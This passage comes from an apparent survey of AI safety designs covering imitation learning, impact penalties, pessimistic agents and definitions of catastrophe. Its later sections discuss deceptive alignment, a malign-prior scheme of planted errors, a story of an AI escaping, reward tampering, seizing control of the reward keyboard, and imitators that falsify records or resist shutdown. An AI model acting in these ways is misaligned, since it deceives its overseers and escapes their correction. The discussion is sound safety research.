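*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) connects causal confusion to another fault, which arises when the demonstrator knows something the imitator doesn't. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate this fault with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. An imitator trained on recordings of the expert doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. Because the opened box always held the prize in the recordings, the imitator then becomes certain that it has chosen correctly, although the true probability is still one half.

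The error can persist despite evidence against it. Ortega and colleagues also consider five slot machines. One pays out 75% of the time, and the others pay out 25% of the time. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the imitator tries machine 3 and wins nothing. This should lower the probability that machine 3 is the best from 20% to about 8%. But if the imitator treats its own choice as though the expert had made it, the probability rises to 33%. In one of three sample runs, an imitator that made this mistake played the same wrong machine 19 times out of 20. In three runs without the mistake, the imitator ended up playing mostly the best machine.

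The remedy is to treat each of the imitator's own actions as an *intervention*, a change made from outside that gives no evidence about the action's usual causes. The imitator then learns from the results of its actions but not from the fact that it chose them. Cohen and colleagues' querying imitator follows this rule, since only the demonstrator's choices change the weights of its models.

To train a network to do this, Ortega and colleagues have the expert correct the imitator as it acts, much as in DAgger. Recordings alone are generally not enough, however many there are, because they don't show what an expert with the same hidden knowledge would have done after the imitator's choice. This limits Foster and colleagues' more hopeful results for behaviour cloning, which assume that one of the available policies matches the demonstrator. But the problem disappears if the imitator's observations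 reveal the hidden fact.

### Reading danger from how carefully people act

The care people take may also reveal a danger that neither the designer's features nor the recorded outcomes show. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023) point out in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* that a person will avoid both a puddle and a cliff. An agent that infers a reward from the chosen routes may be unable to tell which is worse, even though people take much more care near the cliff.

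In their gridworld, the player can pay for a level of care c, which makes the avatar move as intended with probability 1 − 2⁻ᶜ. Each extra unit of care costs the same and halves the chance of a slip. If every slip led over the cliff, a player who paid for a tenth unit would be treating the fall as at least 1,024 times as costly as a unit of care, while one who stopped at three units would be treating it as less than 16 times as costly.

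Without information about how careful the player was being, a standard method greatly underestimated how bad it was to fall off the cliff, even after 10,000 runs by a computer player. With that information, ten runs by one of the researchers were enough to show how severe the fall was, although the estimates varied considerably. The player indicated the level of care directly by holding down a key. Hanslope and Aitchison leave it to later work to infer care from ordinary behaviour, such as how fast someone moves. The method also depends on the person recognising the danger, so it would not reveal a hazard that people don't know about either.

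### Hiding the fact that matters

Many of the tests described so far gave each design the facts it needed. Agents with impact penalties could usually see the whole state of their gridworlds, and the imitator at the travel agency could see which client it was serving. A fairer comparison would test the designs in the same simulated office and hide one important fact at a time.

Researchers could first mark a payroll list as confidential where both the demonstrators and the imitator can see it, and base the penalty only on the number of moved objects. They could then include wet floors in the penalty's features but let only the demonstrators hear a cleaning machine. Finally, they could hide a hazard from both agents and have the demonstrators slow down near it. In each case, they would record the damage and whether the agent stopped or asked for help before causing it.

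If an agent with a learned description of the office kept the payroll secret, Osogami's objection would be somewhat weaker. If imitators walked onto the wet floor without making a query, designers would need to check what the demonstrators can perceive before relying on an imitator to ask when it is unsure.

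## Are catastrophes prevented, or only made less likely?

An agent may have all the information its design requires and still fail one time in a million. That rate would be excellent if each failure were a broken vase, but it could be far too high if each were a catastrophe and thousands of copies of the agent were running. The designs offer different guarantees about such rare failures, and most of these guarantees depend on a number that the designer has to choose well.

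### The narrow range of safe penalty weights

With an impact penalty, that number is λ. If nothing caps its reward, the delivery robot walks round the vase only when λ is between about 2.49 and 2.67. Above 0.8 ÷ 0.3 = 2.67, the penalty for walking exceeds the reward, so the robot does nothing. Below (10 − 0.8) ÷ (4 − 0.3) = 2.49, the extra reward for seizing the doors and lifts exceeds the extra penalty, so the robot seizes them. If the seizure is worth 11 instead of 10, the lower limit rises to 2.76, above the upper limit, so no value of λ makes the robot walk round the vase.

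| λ | Seizure worth 10 | Seizure worth 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.49 | Seizes the lifts | Seizes the lifts |
| 2.49 to 2.67 | Walks round the vase | Seizes the lifts |
| 2.67 to 2.75 | Does nothing | Seizes the lifts |
| Above 2.75 | Does nothing | Does nothing |

The range disappears because the penalty is proportional to impact. A robot that seized the lifts 7.5% of the time and otherwise did nothing would have an average impact of 0.3, the same as a robot that always walks round the vase. If seizing the lifts is worth 11, this gamble earns 0.825 on average, while the walk earns 0.8, so the gamble scores higher at every λ. At every λ, then, either seizing the lifts or doing nothing must also score higher than the walk.

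Lindner and colleagues warn that the usual way of tuning λ can miss the safe range. A designer typically starts with a high value and lowers it until the agent does its job. Suppose the designer starts at 3 and goes down in steps of 0.3. The robot does nothing at 3 or 2.7, then seizes the lifts at 2.4. Smaller steps would have found the safe range, but the designer doesn't know how wide it is and may not discover that λ is too low until the disaster happens. Lindner and colleagues add that Armstrong and Levinstein also found the useful range small and hard to locate safely.

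The designer could tune λ in simulation. Lindner and colleagues recommend a series of tests that increasingly resemble the real setting, including extreme ones. But if the seizure is worth 10 in the simulation and 11 in the real building, a λ of 2.6 that passed every test leads to a seizure on the first day.

They also point out that λ can stand in for a fixed limit on impact. A designer who wants the robot's impact to stay below 0.4 could look for a λ that produces the same behaviour as that limit. Such a λ exists as long as the seizure is worth less than about 10.67. Above that, no λ reproduces the limit, though the limit would still make the robot walk even if the seizure were worth a million. But a fixed limit blocks useful tasks that need a larger impact, and it fails as badly as a penalty if the formula measures the impact incorrectly.

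The robot's difficulty is a general one. Overman and Bayati show that their version of the penalty excludes every harmful action if λ is at least B/κ. Here B is the most that any action can gain over the default, and κ is the smallest penalty term, before multiplying by λ, of any harmful action. If the seizure is the only harm that counts, B/κ is 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5, which is inside the safe range. If a broken vase counts too, B/κ is 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20, and with λ that high the robot never moves. If there is no upper limit on what an action can gain, no finite λ is enough.

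The strongest reason to cap the task reward, as Armstrong and Levinstein proposed, is that a mistake in λ then causes only an ordinary accident, provided the impact is measured correctly. With a cap of 1, the robot walks for any λ between 1 and 2.67, and if λ is below 1, it breaks a vase instead of destroying the building.

Overman and Bayati's other guarantee limits the average loss. This offers little protection against a single disaster, because one ruinous step in a million adds at most a millionth to the average.

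Lindner and colleagues suggest another use for the penalty that depends less on λ. The agent could treat a large penalty as a reason to ask the designer for feedback, especially when the task reward favors the penalized action. It would ask about the seizure plan, for example, because that plan has both a high reward and a high impact.

### What a demonstrator would hardly ever do

For an imitator, the corresponding guarantee is that if a bad event would have been very improbable with the human demonstrator making every decision, it stays improbable when the imitator takes over. Cohen and colleagues call this "preserving unlikeliness", and it applies to the imitator that queries the demonstrator when its models disagree.

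Let p be the probability that the event happens within t steps under the demonstrator. Let s = k(24/w + 12)/α³, the quantity that limited the imitator's queries, where k is the number of possible actions, w the starting weight of the true model and α the threshold for keeping a model. Then, with the terms slightly rearranged,

P(event happens and the true model is always kept) ≤ t²s / ( 27 · [ln( Y / ln(1 + Y) )]³ )

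where Y = (t²s / 27p)^(1/3). As p falls towards zero, so does the bound. If the demonstrator would never cause the event, the imitator never causes it either, as long as the true model is among those it keeps.

However, the bound falls very slowly as p shrinks. When p is tiny, the bound is roughly t²s divided by the cube of ln(1/p), so squaring p makes it only eight times smaller. With four actions, w = 0.1 and α = 0.001, the bound for a single step drops below 100% only if p is less than about 10⁻⁴³⁵⁴, far below the probability of any event in a real office. The theorem proves that the risk shrinks as p does, but it doesn't give designers a usable number.

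Over short periods, simple arithmetic gives a much better bound. When the true model is among those kept, the imitator's own probability of taking an action is never higher than the demonstrator's. Queries can add to that probability, because the demonstrator then chooses the action. An imitator that queries 29% of the time therefore makes any action at most 1.29 times as likely as it would be if the demonstrator were always acting. Over ten such steps the factor is at most 13, so an event with a one-in-a-million chance stays below 13 in a million. Over a hundred steps the factor could be 100 billion. A useful long-term guarantee therefore depends on how quickly queries become rare. Cohen and colleagues have only loose bounds on this and don't know whether better ones are possible.

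The imitator may also drop the true model, a case the theorem doesn't cover. The probability of this is at most α/w, or 1% with the figures above, whatever the value of p.

The theorem also requires what Cohen and colleagues call fairness: the surroundings must respond to an action in the same way no matter who chose it. An office may not meet this condition, because a colleague who would question a person carrying a server out of the building might assume that a robot had been told to do it.

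Unlike earlier results on imitation, the theorem is relevant even when harm has no upper limit. The older bounds assume that no step can cause more than a fixed amount of harm. Cohen and colleagues argue that this assumption doesn't reflect how people treat risk. People tolerate a one-in-ten chance of bad events, but they keep the chance of most truly devastating ones well below 1%. A rise from one in a billion to 1% should therefore cause much more alarm than a rise from 1% to 2%, since the events that people keep so rare are probably the worst ones.

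### Human error, repeated a million times

Even a perfect imitator repeats the demonstrator's mistakes. People in the robot's office go straight through the vase 4% of the time, so a perfect imitator breaks 40,000 vases in a million deliveries. The table compares this imitator with other designs from earlier sections, including the slightly faulty imitator that gives the seizure plan a probability of one in a million. The vase figures assume that someone keeps replacing the vases and that deliveries continue whatever happens.

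| Design | Vases broken in a million deliveries | Chance of at least one seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Impact penalty, λ = 2.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Impact penalty, λ = 2.4 | 0 | 100%, on the first delivery |
| Perfect imitator | 40,000 | 0% |
| Slightly faulty imitator | 40,000 | 63% |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1, based on the faulty imitator | 400,000 | Over 99.99% |

The penalised robot makes the same choice every time, so it is either entirely safe or disastrous from the start. An imitator's failures are spread out over time, which gives its owners a chance to notice the broken vases and correct the fault, unless the first failure is itself a disaster.

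People also cause disasters, such as wars and reactor accidents. Suppose a person has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing one with any given decision. Someone who makes a million decisions in a working life has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. A thousand imitators with the same risk per decision, each making a million decisions a year, would cause about one disaster a year on average. A human workforce making as many decisions would do the same, so imitation doesn't make any single decision more dangerous. But an important reason to build imitators is that they are cheap to copy, and more copies would make more decisions and so cause more disasters.

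Human institutions also have checks that an individual's record doesn't show. If a supervisor catches nine out of ten of an employee's dangerous mistakes, an agent that imitates the employee and works without the supervisor will let through ten times as many as the office it replaces. Designers can train the agent on records of people who are more careful, or keep the supervisor. Neither would help much with mistakes that everyone makes.

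Imitation is therefore a much more convincing safeguard against catastrophes that no person would cause, such as the deliberate extermination of humanity, than against those that people cause by accident.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that does seek reward but avoids doing anything for the first time. It starts with a collection of *world-models*, each a complete guess at how the world responds to actions and what reward follows, and gives each a weight. It also has a *mentor*, such as a person, who can choose an action in its place. At every step the agent does the following:

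1. It updates the weights from what it has observed.
2. It keeps the most plausible world-models, starting from the top, until their combined weight exceeds β, a number just below 1 that sets how pessimistic the agent is.
3. It works out how well each policy would do in the worst of the kept models, and picks the policy for which this worst case is best.
4. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result beats the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, the agent defers to the mentor. It also defers if its best worst case is zero.

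Suppose the delivery robot has three world-models, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

| World-model | Weight | Walk round the vase | Seize the doors and lifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| B | 15% | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| C | 5% | 0.8 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.785 | 0.935 |
| Worst case, β = 0.9 | | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Worst case, β = 0.99 | | 0.7 | 0 |

A robot that chose plans by their average reward across the models would seize the lifts. So would a pessimistic robot with β = 0.9, because models A and B make up 95% of the weight, which lets it ignore C. With β = 0.99 it has to include C, which makes seizing the lifts the worst plan available. A large reward in one model can't outweigh the zero in another, so the pessimistic robot avoids the problem that made λ so hard to choose.

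Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event. Their argument uses a twin of the true world-model that agrees with it until event E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, both models predict the same observations, so the twin keeps its weight relative to the true model. If the twin is among the kept models, any action that causes E has a worst case of zero. The agent will choose something else or, if every policy's worst case is zero, hand the decision to the mentor. The earlier argument for why a KL penalty can fail is almost identical, because a model of a person may also have a twin that behaves differently once something new happens. The agent in that argument benefits from the twin, whereas a pessimistic agent has to plan against it.

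If the twin's starting weight is v, the theorem says that

P(the agent never causes E before the mentor does) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/v

With v = 0.001 and β = 0.99999, this is 99%. With β = 0.99, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. The designer doesn't have to describe E, or even be able to recognise it when it happens, which is a great advantage over listing dangers in advance. But v is smaller for events that are harder to describe. If the weight halves with every extra bit of description, an event that takes 20 more bits needs 1 − β to be about a million times smaller for the same guarantee, so a single β doesn't cover every catastrophe equally well.

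The proof assumes that the agent's models include both the true world and the twin. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and those the agent actually receives must stay above some positive minimum. The results about performance also require the agent's models of the mentor to include the true mentor. Under these assumptions, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and the chance that it defers shrinks to zero, but Cohen and Hutter can't say how soon. The calculation is also intractable unless the models are very simple.

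The guarantee applies to welcome events too. A robot pessimistic enough to leave the lifts alone may also never deliver parcels before the office opens, unless the mentor does so first. The guarantee also stops applying to an event once there is a precedent, so if the mentor breaks a vase, it no longer covers breaking vases.

Cohen and Hutter grant that an agent that simply imitates the mentor should also do as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. It would also mostly do what the mentor does, though perhaps with a weaker guarantee. They argue for the pessimistic agent because it may do much better than the mentor, but they prove this only for a toy example. In it, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, and heads earns twice as much. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however high β is.

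They suggest, hesitantly, that in realistic tasks people very often fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real, given what those people have seen, and they expect a 99% pessimistic agent to do better than people. That is plausible, but 99% may not be enough pessimism for the safety theorem, as the example with v = 0.001 shows. How much of the advantage would remain at 99.999% is unknown.

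Cohen and Hutter also give an informal argument about an agent that might seize control of its own reward. Suppose an operator types the reward at a keyboard. The agent might have one world-model in which the reward is whatever someone types, and another in which it is the operator's satisfaction. An ordinary agent could gain by taking over the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models would value the takeover at the lower of the two predictions, which is presumably close to zero. Cohen and Hutter don't claim this settles the matter, and they think the worrying half of the argument deserves more weight than the reassuring half.

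### What a catastrophe is worse than

None of these guarantees specifies how bad an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose a scale with two fixed points. The first, the *baseline value*, is how well things would go, by the designer's true preferences, if nobody deployed the agent. The second, the *orthogonal value*, is how well they would go if the world followed a course that had nothing to do with those preferences. To make this exact, they use the course of events that the shortest computer program can describe. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, between 0 and 1, if

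V ≤ baseline − η · (baseline − orthogonal)

Most theoretical work measures performance against the best possible agent, but an agent can fall far short of the best and still do good. The worst possible outcome is no better a reference point, because a malicious agent would aim for it, while an indifferent agent can do great harm without reaching it. People who cut down a rainforest, for example, ruin the lives of its animals without trying to make them suffer, and the result is less terrible than deliberate torture.

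For Marklund and colleagues, a catastrophe undoes what people have achieved. They illustrate the scale of such a loss with the game *Minecraft*, in which players build with blocks. In their example, a designer has spent a long time building a city. The game worlds that are simplest to describe consist of random blocks or empty air, and the city is gone in both. Losing it is a catastrophe for the designer, though a designer with a phobia of spiders might find a city of spider-shaped buildings even worse.

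In a simple gridworld from the same paper, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that lowered the value to 7.7, perhaps by breaking a vase, would be catastrophic only to degree 0.01. One that lowered it to 3.9 would be catastrophic to degree 0.5.

But V is an average over everything that might happen, so it can hide rare disasters. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of raising the value to 8.8 and otherwise reduces it to 0. Its average is 7.92, slightly above the baseline, so by this definition its performance isn't catastrophic to any degree, despite a one in ten chance of ruin. The scale would suit rare disasters better if the designer applied it to each possible course of events and limited the probability of the worst ones.

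Harm in the distant future can go uncounted in the same way. The gridworld's discount factor is 0.9, so losing all rewards from step 100 onwards lowers the value by only about 0.003% if rewards would otherwise have stayed constant. An agent that took control of a building but kept it running well would count as catastrophic only if the designer's preferences gave enough weight to people being in charge.

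### Evidence about events too rare to observe

Testing alone can't show that a design prevents catastrophes. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a million runs, researchers would need about three million independent runs without a failure, in conditions like those the agent will later face. For a rate below one in a billion, they would need about three billion such runs.

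Researchers could learn more from experiments in which disaster is easy to reach. To test an impact penalty, one team could choose λ in a simulated office, and a second team could then raise the reward for a ruinous plan without telling the first. If the agent still rejected the plan at ten or a hundred times the original reward, its refusal would not be due to a lucky choice of λ. To test a practical approximation of the pessimistic agent, the second team could choose an unprecedented disaster after the first had fixed β, and record whether the agent deferred to its mentor before causing it.

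Research on imitators needs better mathematics as well as tests. The current result describes only what happens in the limit, so engineers need a more practical one. For example, a proof might show that an imitator with an approximately correct model of its demonstrator is at most ten times as likely as that person to cause any given disaster. Engineers would still have to multiply that risk by the number of copies of the imitator.

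## Could a capable imitator of people become dangerous?

The guarantees for imitators assume that the system has a nearly correct model of its demonstrator. Several writers have suggested that a system trained only to copy people might develop a planner with its own goals, which could eventually control what the system does. Cohen and Hutter argue that an imitator that wiped out humanity would be imitating people very poorly. They collected six arguments that this might happen anyway, restated them in their own words, and replied to each. Some of the restatements differ from the originals in ways that affect the reply. Two of the six arguments, by Paul Christiano and Gwern Branwen, describe dangers that the two writers consider possible but not likely.

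### When perfect planning is simpler than human planning

David Krueger (2019) argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that because people plan, a flexible system that learns to predict a person's decisions should end up with something like that person's planning process inside it. The copy probably won't be exact, and Krueger worries that a slightly different planner would adopt dangerous intermediate goals, such as gaining power.

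In his example, the person plans only a certain number of steps ahead, or stops caring about further gains beyond some point. The system learns to plan the same way but without the limit, because a description without the limit is shorter, and many learning methods favour the shorter of two descriptions if both fit the records.

How much this matters depends on what the records contain. Suppose an office worker plans deliveries only up to the end of the shift. One model of the worker includes this limit. A second model leaves it out, which makes it 10 bits shorter and gives it 1,024 times the starting weight. The two models usually predict the same choices, but they differ when the worker could stay late to prepare for the next day. If the correct model gives going home a probability of 90% and the other gives it 10%, each record of the worker going home favours the correct model by a factor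 of 9. After three of these records the simpler model still has more weight, but after four the correct model has more than six times as much.

Cohen and Hutter answer a more extreme version of the argument, in which "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", and the optimal way usually begins with taking control of humanity. They reply that nobody has ever pursued a goal that way. Even someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper behaves nothing like an agent that takes over the world to make sure the paper succeeds. The records are therefore strong evidence against the simpler idea.

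An imitator might still use the optimal planner in the few situations where people act optimally. Cohen and Hutter consider this unlikely, because a model that switches between two kinds of planner is a complicated way to describe all the records. This protection would disappear if every recorded action were optimal, but people can't recognise optimal actions well enough to collect such records.

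This is a good answer to the planner that takes over the world, but a weaker one to the planner in Krueger's own example, which may have ordinary human abilities and merely look too far ahead. Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced learner will probably make a small change to a model if it would explain the data better. But the change has to improve the prediction of something on record, and there is no record of an office worker declining to seize the lifts if the worker never had the chance.

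In the comments on *imitation learning considered unsafe*, one reader proposes training a second system to tell the imitator's actions from the person's. Even a simple system could flag taking over a laboratory by force as something the person would never do, but detecting subtler plans might require examining the imitator's internal workings. Krueger replies that he doesn't expect such a reliable check in time, and that he is concerned with systems people might actually build in the coming decades. Cohen and Hutter's argument is about imitators advanced enough to imitate well, so it gives less reassurance about the cruder ones that come first.

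Krueger also gives reasons why the danger may be small. Mistakes in imitation may be fairly harmless, and designers might be able to exclude models that plan. A pure imitator would act on a mistaken model only in proportion to the weight it gives that model, whereas a reward-seeking agent constrained to act like the imitator could seek out the mistake.

### Other minds as an explanation of the data

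Christiano made a stranger argument in a 2016 essay, *What does the universal prior actually look like?* It concerns the idealised learner described earlier, which halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. The argument has four steps:

1. To predict a person's next action, a program has to describe the laws of physics and then pick out that person from everything else in the universe. This takes many bits, so a shorter explanation may exist.
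2. Some very short programs describe whole universes with simple laws. If they run for long enough, intelligent beings may evolve in some of those universes.
3. Such beings might work out that someone elsewhere is using programs like theirs to make predictions. By controlling what their own universe outputs, they could influence that person's decisions.
4. They would imitate the expected data until their program had gained enough weight, then output a well-timed error. If the learner were imitating a human, the error would be an action that served the beings' interests.

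Cohen and Hutter object that the explanation doesn't need the beings. For the scheme to work, the beings must look for places where predictions are important and exploitable, and then happen to choose the right one. A program could choose among the same places without simulating anybody. It would make no deliberate errors in predicting the person, because it would contain no one to plan them.

The invented figures below show what is at stake. They give the number of bits each explanation needs.

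| Explanation of the data | General description | Picking out this person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, then the person's location | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| A direct choice among important places | 90 | 150 | 240 |
| Simulated beings who make that choice | 110 | 150 | 260 |

The direct choice is 20 bits shorter than the version with the beings, so it has about a million times the weight. If describing the beings took only 60 bits, their version would be 30 bits shorter than the direct choice and have about a billion times its weight. Christiano and Cohen therefore disagree about whether a universe that will eventually produce such beings is easier to describe than the idea of an important place. Christiano thinks the universe is much easier, because life could arise from very simple laws. Cohen thinks the beings' version contains the same complications and adds more, since the beings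 also have to guess which part of their universe counts as its output. Neither has calculated the number of bits.

Cohen and Hutter add that if simulated beings were the simplest explanation, people ought to believe the same about their own lives. They compare this to Descartes's worry that a demon might be feeding him everything he saw. The comparison makes the conclusion look absurd, but Christiano could accept it as true of the idealised learner, whose beliefs he expects to be very strange.

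It is less clear that the argument applies to any real system. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a later post, points out that no program can carry out the idealised learner's full calculation. Beings inside a program therefore couldn't carry it out or simulate anyone who did, so the argument has to be about approximations. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* gives the argument some credence but keeps many reservations. For the argument to apply to a network trained on office work, the network would also need enough computing power to simulate a civilisation, and doing so would have to help it predict office workers better. These doubts make this the least pressing of the three main arguments.

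If the problem did arise, Cohen's querying imitator would have some protection. A hostile program could make it ask the demonstrator more often, but couldn't make it take an action the true model rules out, as long as the imitator still keeps the true model.

### A planner that behaves well until training ends

The best-known argument comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They consider a trained network that has itself become an optimiser, meaning that it searches for actions that serve some goal. Training selects the network for its behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. An agent that maximises light and one that maximises button presses will act identically.

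With enough varied training, the network may come to represent the goal its designers had in mind. Training may make that goal the network's own, or the network may learn what its designers want as a fact about the world while its own goal stays different. In the second case, the network might pursue the designers' goal only to avoid being changed by training. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*.

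They illustrate this with a robot in a small grid. The designers reward it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as many times as possible. It makes five runs, and training can change its goal only after the first and second. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its goal to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it keeps its goal and can reach B on the last three. The robot therefore reaches B most often by going to A until training ends.

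This requires the network to have a goal that covers what happens after training has changed the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The network must also represent the fact that training is selecting it for a particular goal, and must predict that the threat of change will end.

Cohen and Hutter first point out that the robot learns from reward, not by imitation. They then construct a version for imitators, in which one part of the network can predict what a person would do and another part pursues a goal. During training, the goal-directed part passes on the prediction. Once the system is in use, that part substitutes its own plan.

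Their first objection is that the goal-directed part would have no reason to believe that it has a future. Training favours it only if it helps the network predict people accurately. To do that, it needs to know what its choices do within a single calculation, and nothing it has observed shows those choices affecting the outside world. It may know a lot about offices, people and computers without expecting to exist after the next change to the network.

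This objection is strongest for a system that makes one isolated prediction at a time. An imitator that runs an office for months sees the results of its earlier actions, so a model of itself as something that persists would help it predict what comes next. It would also learn how training works from text about AI. None of this gives the network a goal that extends past training, but it makes the required knowledge easier to acquire.

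Cohen and Hutter's second objection is that training would gradually remove the goal-directed part. As long as that part always approves the human prediction, a fixed instruction to approve would do the same job. Training could then put its parameters to better use, such as spotting exceptions to the usual prediction. The goal-directed part can't prevent this, because its only choice is whether to approve. They expect the same result if one set of parameters handles both the prediction and the goal-directed reasoning. They compare this to a network that has learned to identify the subjects of images and the artists on audio recordings. If training continues with images alone, the network gradually loses its ability to identify artists.

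But training may not gradually remove a part that has no effect on the output. Suppose the goal-directed part acts only through a switch that passes on a share 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) of the human prediction. At x = 10, this share is 99.995%, and a small change in x changes it by only about 0.00005 times as much. Training adjusts parameters according to how much they affect the error, so it would barely change anything that acts through this switch. Methods that steadily shrink unused parameters would still weaken the goal-directed part. It is also unclear how such a part could have developed, since it doesn't make the predictions more accurate.

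Cohen and Hutter say that their second objection is not conclusive, and that networks which reuse the same parameters in several places complicate it. But they do show that the argument about agents trained on reward does not automatically apply to imitators. Hubinger and colleagues also distinguished the two cases in 2023. They list a deceptive, power-seeking agent among the things a language model might turn out to be, but they expect prediction to be easier to give a network as a goal than any other they know of, because it is such a simple objective.

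### Thinking, planning and playing a part

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals in order to decide how to think. Cohen and Hutter consider how this applies to imitators. A good predictor has to decide what to pay attention to, and the part that decides might seize control of the world to get more computing power. They reply that making the next prediction accurate is a very short-term goal, and that the simplest account of this part's decisions covers their effects only until the calculation ends. Hubinger and colleagues agree that a predictor would not turn the world into a supercomputer if it made each output as accurate as possible without trying to make later ones easier, though it might if it were predicting an agent that would.

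In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that if a system can simulate a human who reasons from ends to means, it contains the ability to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter accept this but deny that the ability is dangerous in itself. A planning routine might produce a series of emails that would get a computer built, but nothing happens unless another part of the system sends them. An imitator would send only the emails it predicts the person would send. This reply is sound for a pure imitator, but later training on reward could lead the system to use the same ability in other ways.

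Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) describes a system that reads about a fictional evil AI called Clippy. The system assigns a 0.001% chance to being Clippy, starts to act accordingly, and treats its own actions as further evidence. Cohen and Hutter reply that a system imitating human authors could write about a takeover but could not carry one out, because no author knows a plan that would work. The system in the story is also not a pure imitator, because it learns from reward as well, and the enormous reward that Clippy could collect makes such a small probability matter. But the system escapes through an ordinary attack on a badly written website, and plenty of people know how to carry out such an attack, so human ignorance would not prevent an imitator from doing that much harm.

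### Faithful copies of human faults

All six arguments require the system to do something a person wouldn't do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) raises a concern about systems that do what people would. People deceive others and behave immorally to advance their own interests, and an AI with human-like agency could do the same. Even if it only imitated human goals and ways of thinking, it could run many copies of itself at once and exchange information much faster than people can. Bengio and colleagues argue that an ordinary human instinct for self-preservation could be a serious danger in such a system. Cohen also argues, in separate work, that imitation probably wouldn't cause extinction.

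The two positions are compatible, because Cohen and Hutter's conclusion concerns only human extinction. Some people commit fraud, blackmail others or refuse to be switched off, so an imitator could do these things and still be accurate. The argument applies only partly even to a seizure of power that left most people alive, because nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, but many people have taken control of a country.

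Suppose one office worker in a thousand would falsify records to avoid losing a job. If an imitator were trained on all the workers and 10,000 copies of it faced that threat, about ten would falsify records, and an office might cope with that. If the imitator were instead trained on one worker who happened to be dishonest, all 10,000 copies might do it at once. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* makes the related point that society could probably recover from isolated failures of deceptive networks but might not if many systems failed together.

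The designer can choose honest demonstrators but can't easily know how they would behave under pressures they have never faced. No demonstrator has ever been a program about to be shut down, so the imitator has to extrapolate from how people respond to dismissal or death, and people often resist both. The reader who proposed a second system to check the imitator assumed instead that the person being imitated would accept correction, so that any resistance by the imitator would stand out.

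A further difficulty is that an imitator of human writing has to predict everyone who writes. It must continue a swindler's letter as accurately as a doctor's advice, so its honesty depends partly on whom it is predicting. Hubinger and colleagues observe that nobody should trust a person doing their best to mimic a malign superintelligence, and that the same applies to an AI of human ability.

Bengio and colleagues would avoid the problem by training a system to explain human behaviour instead of imitating it. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would estimate how likely it is that a statement is true or that an action will cause harm, and would have no goals in the world. It could check the plans of a less trustworthy agent and block those that were too risky. It would need to understand deception to predict it, but it could predict that a person will lie without lying itself. The proposal is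 a research plan, and it includes several precautions against a hidden agent developing inside the system.

### Separating imitation from reward training

Bengio and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 as evidence that current AI systems can behave deceptively, and say that this tendency appears to grow with the computing power used in training. They also mention a developer that saw one of its models try and fail to tamper with its own reward. We can learn little about pure imitation from these findings, because the leading language models are also trained with reinforcement learning. Bengio and colleagues accept that a capability such as deception could come from either imitation or reinforcement learning.

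The two stages can also combine. Suppose people in some situation lie 2% of the time, and a text predictor has learned to do the same. The developer then trains it with a reward that is 1 higher for a successful lie, and a penalty of 0.25 per nat of divergence from the original predictor. By the formula given earlier for such penalties, the best policy lies about 53% of the time. If people had lied in only two of a million cases, the same training would raise the rate to only about 0.01%. Because the model learned to lie by imitation and reward training then made lying more common, a test of the finished model alone can't show how much each stage contributed.

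To separate them, researchers would need to compare the same model, before and after reward training, with people in the same situations. For example, the models and the people might each learn that a manager plans to replace them, and then have a chance to hide a mistake. If the text predictor deceived the manager about as often as people did, that would support the concern about faithful copying. If it rarely did so before reward training but often did afterwards, Cohen and Hutter would have good grounds for treating the two kinds of system separately. Researchers should also test predictors trained on different selections of text, such as one without stories about rogue AI, to see which traits come from what people write about machines.

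Krueger's argument needs a different test. Researchers could record a simulated planner that looks only ten steps ahead, train imitators on the recordings, and place them where a fifty-step plan would work much better. An imitator that often followed the longer plan would have failed to reproduce the planner's ten-step limit, and the researchers could then measure how many more recordings it needed to learn that limit.

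Researchers could test for deceptive alignment by building a network with a goal-directed part that approves the human prediction only during training, then continuing to train the network to imitate people. If Cohen and Hutter's second objection is right, this part will gradually stop working. If it kept working in networks of several designs, an imitator's good behaviour in training would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

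## What language-model agents show about both designs

Language-model agents already do office work and write software, so researchers can measure their side effects outside gridworlds. The language model in such an agent reads a request, calls tools such as email or a file system, and reads the results before choosing the next step.

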